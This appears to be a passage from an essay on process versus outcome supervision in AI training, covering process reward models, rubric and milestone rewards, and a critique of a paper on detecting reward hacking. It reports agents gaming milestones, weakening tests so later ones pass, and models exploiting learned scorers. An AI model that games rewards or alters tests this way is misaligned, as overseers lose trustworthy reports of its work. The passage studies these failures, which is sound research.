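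The essay accepts that the method solves part of the problem, because training that never passes rewards back through real events can't reinforce an agent for gaining money or influence that later improves its score. But the agent might still come to care about the future, because its expectations about the future help it predict what the overseer will approve of. Approval training offers no special protection against learning the wrong goal when several goals fit the same record.

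### From step labels to rubrics

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision directly in language models on mathematics, where people can check both the answer and the steps. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared them on school word problems. Models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on steps, and needed less labelling. But they more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Reducing such errors required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback.

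OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. People labelled individual steps in many solutions, and the researchers used those labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that process supervision did significantly better than outcome supervision, even when judged by final answers. However, the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of many solutions that another model had written, not to train that model by reinforcement learning. Because the solutions were fixed, the test didn't show how well process supervision works when an agent in training can learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates.

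OpenAI also argued that process supervision makes interpretable reasoning more likely, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways people approve of. That is plausible for mathematics, where each line should follow from the lines before it. But the written steps may not have produced the answer, and the same doubt applies to an agent's stated plans.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, while developing its reasoning model R1. In 2025 it gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model trained against a learned scorer learns to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. R1 learned mathematics and programming mainly from rules that checked the final answer. Its success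 showed that a model can learn long chains of reasoning without step scores, at least where a program can check the result.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical paper from the same year by Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie, helps explain this. It proves that when the data cover the relevant situations well, learning from total scores needs more data than learning from step scores only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This weakens the claim that a learner needs step scores to work out where it went wrong. But the theorem assumes that the total is an accurate sum of the step rewards, so it doesn't apply when the total measures the wrong thing.

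Ought had expected developers to be drawn towards supervising outcomes. On any single measure, a designer can almost always do better by training all the parts of a system together, but the parts then stop having a clear meaning. The same can happen when a manager and a worker develop a private code. Ought hoped that if process-based systems became good enough, developers would feel less pressure to abandon them.

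Later rewards mix the two approaches. For a rubric reward, someone lists the criteria for a good answer, and a grader, usually another language model, checks each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used this method for medical and scientific questions whose answers a simple program can't check. A medical rubric might give points for naming the likely cause, giving a safe dose and saying when to see a doctor. A milestone reward instead gives an agent points for reaching checkpoints during a long job, such as finding the right file, changing it and passing the tests.

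Both can show people which part of a job went wrong. But a milestone usually records only that something happened, not that someone approved of how the agent did it, so an agent can game each milestone just as it can game a final result. An agent trained in the ordinary way might also weaken a test at one milestone so it can pass that test at the next, which is roughly what happened in Farquhar and colleagues' coding environment.

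### Using subtasks to detect reward hacking

If an agent works through named parts, a monitor might show which part produces a hack. *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) describes a system built to test this. A planner sets goals, a coordinator passes them on, and executors carry them out. All three are small neural networks similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A monitor measures how well the executors agree, and diagrams show how activity moves through the parts. The paper reports that splitting tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced reward hacking by 34% across four kinds of failure.

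The evidence for this is weak. The system was trained on 1,000 examples from a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers and tested on 50, with between 0 and 25 test cases for each kind of hacking. The dataset contains conversations, although the paper is about agents that act in the physical world. The thresholds for labeling activity as hacking were chosen by trial, and the paper acknowledges that they may fit the data too closely.

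Hacking was most common with about 4 to 8 subtasks and less common with more, so a designer who split a task into a few sensible parts might have increased hacking. Sahoo and Junkin say that the relation between subtasks and hacking is only a correlation, and that it could come from limits on the networks' capacity rather than from greater interpretability.

Their measurements give another reason for doubt. They treat disagreement among executors as a sign of possible hacking, but the agreement score was 0.164 throughout the test set, so it can't separate hacked answers from honest ones. They also claim that the method detects hacking better than monitoring behaviour does, but their comparison with other approaches lists features instead of detection rates. The loan experiment is a similarly ambitious but more convincing test. Farquhar and colleagues changed one fact that the model was supposed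 to ignore and checked whether its decision changed, without having to interpret the model's internals.
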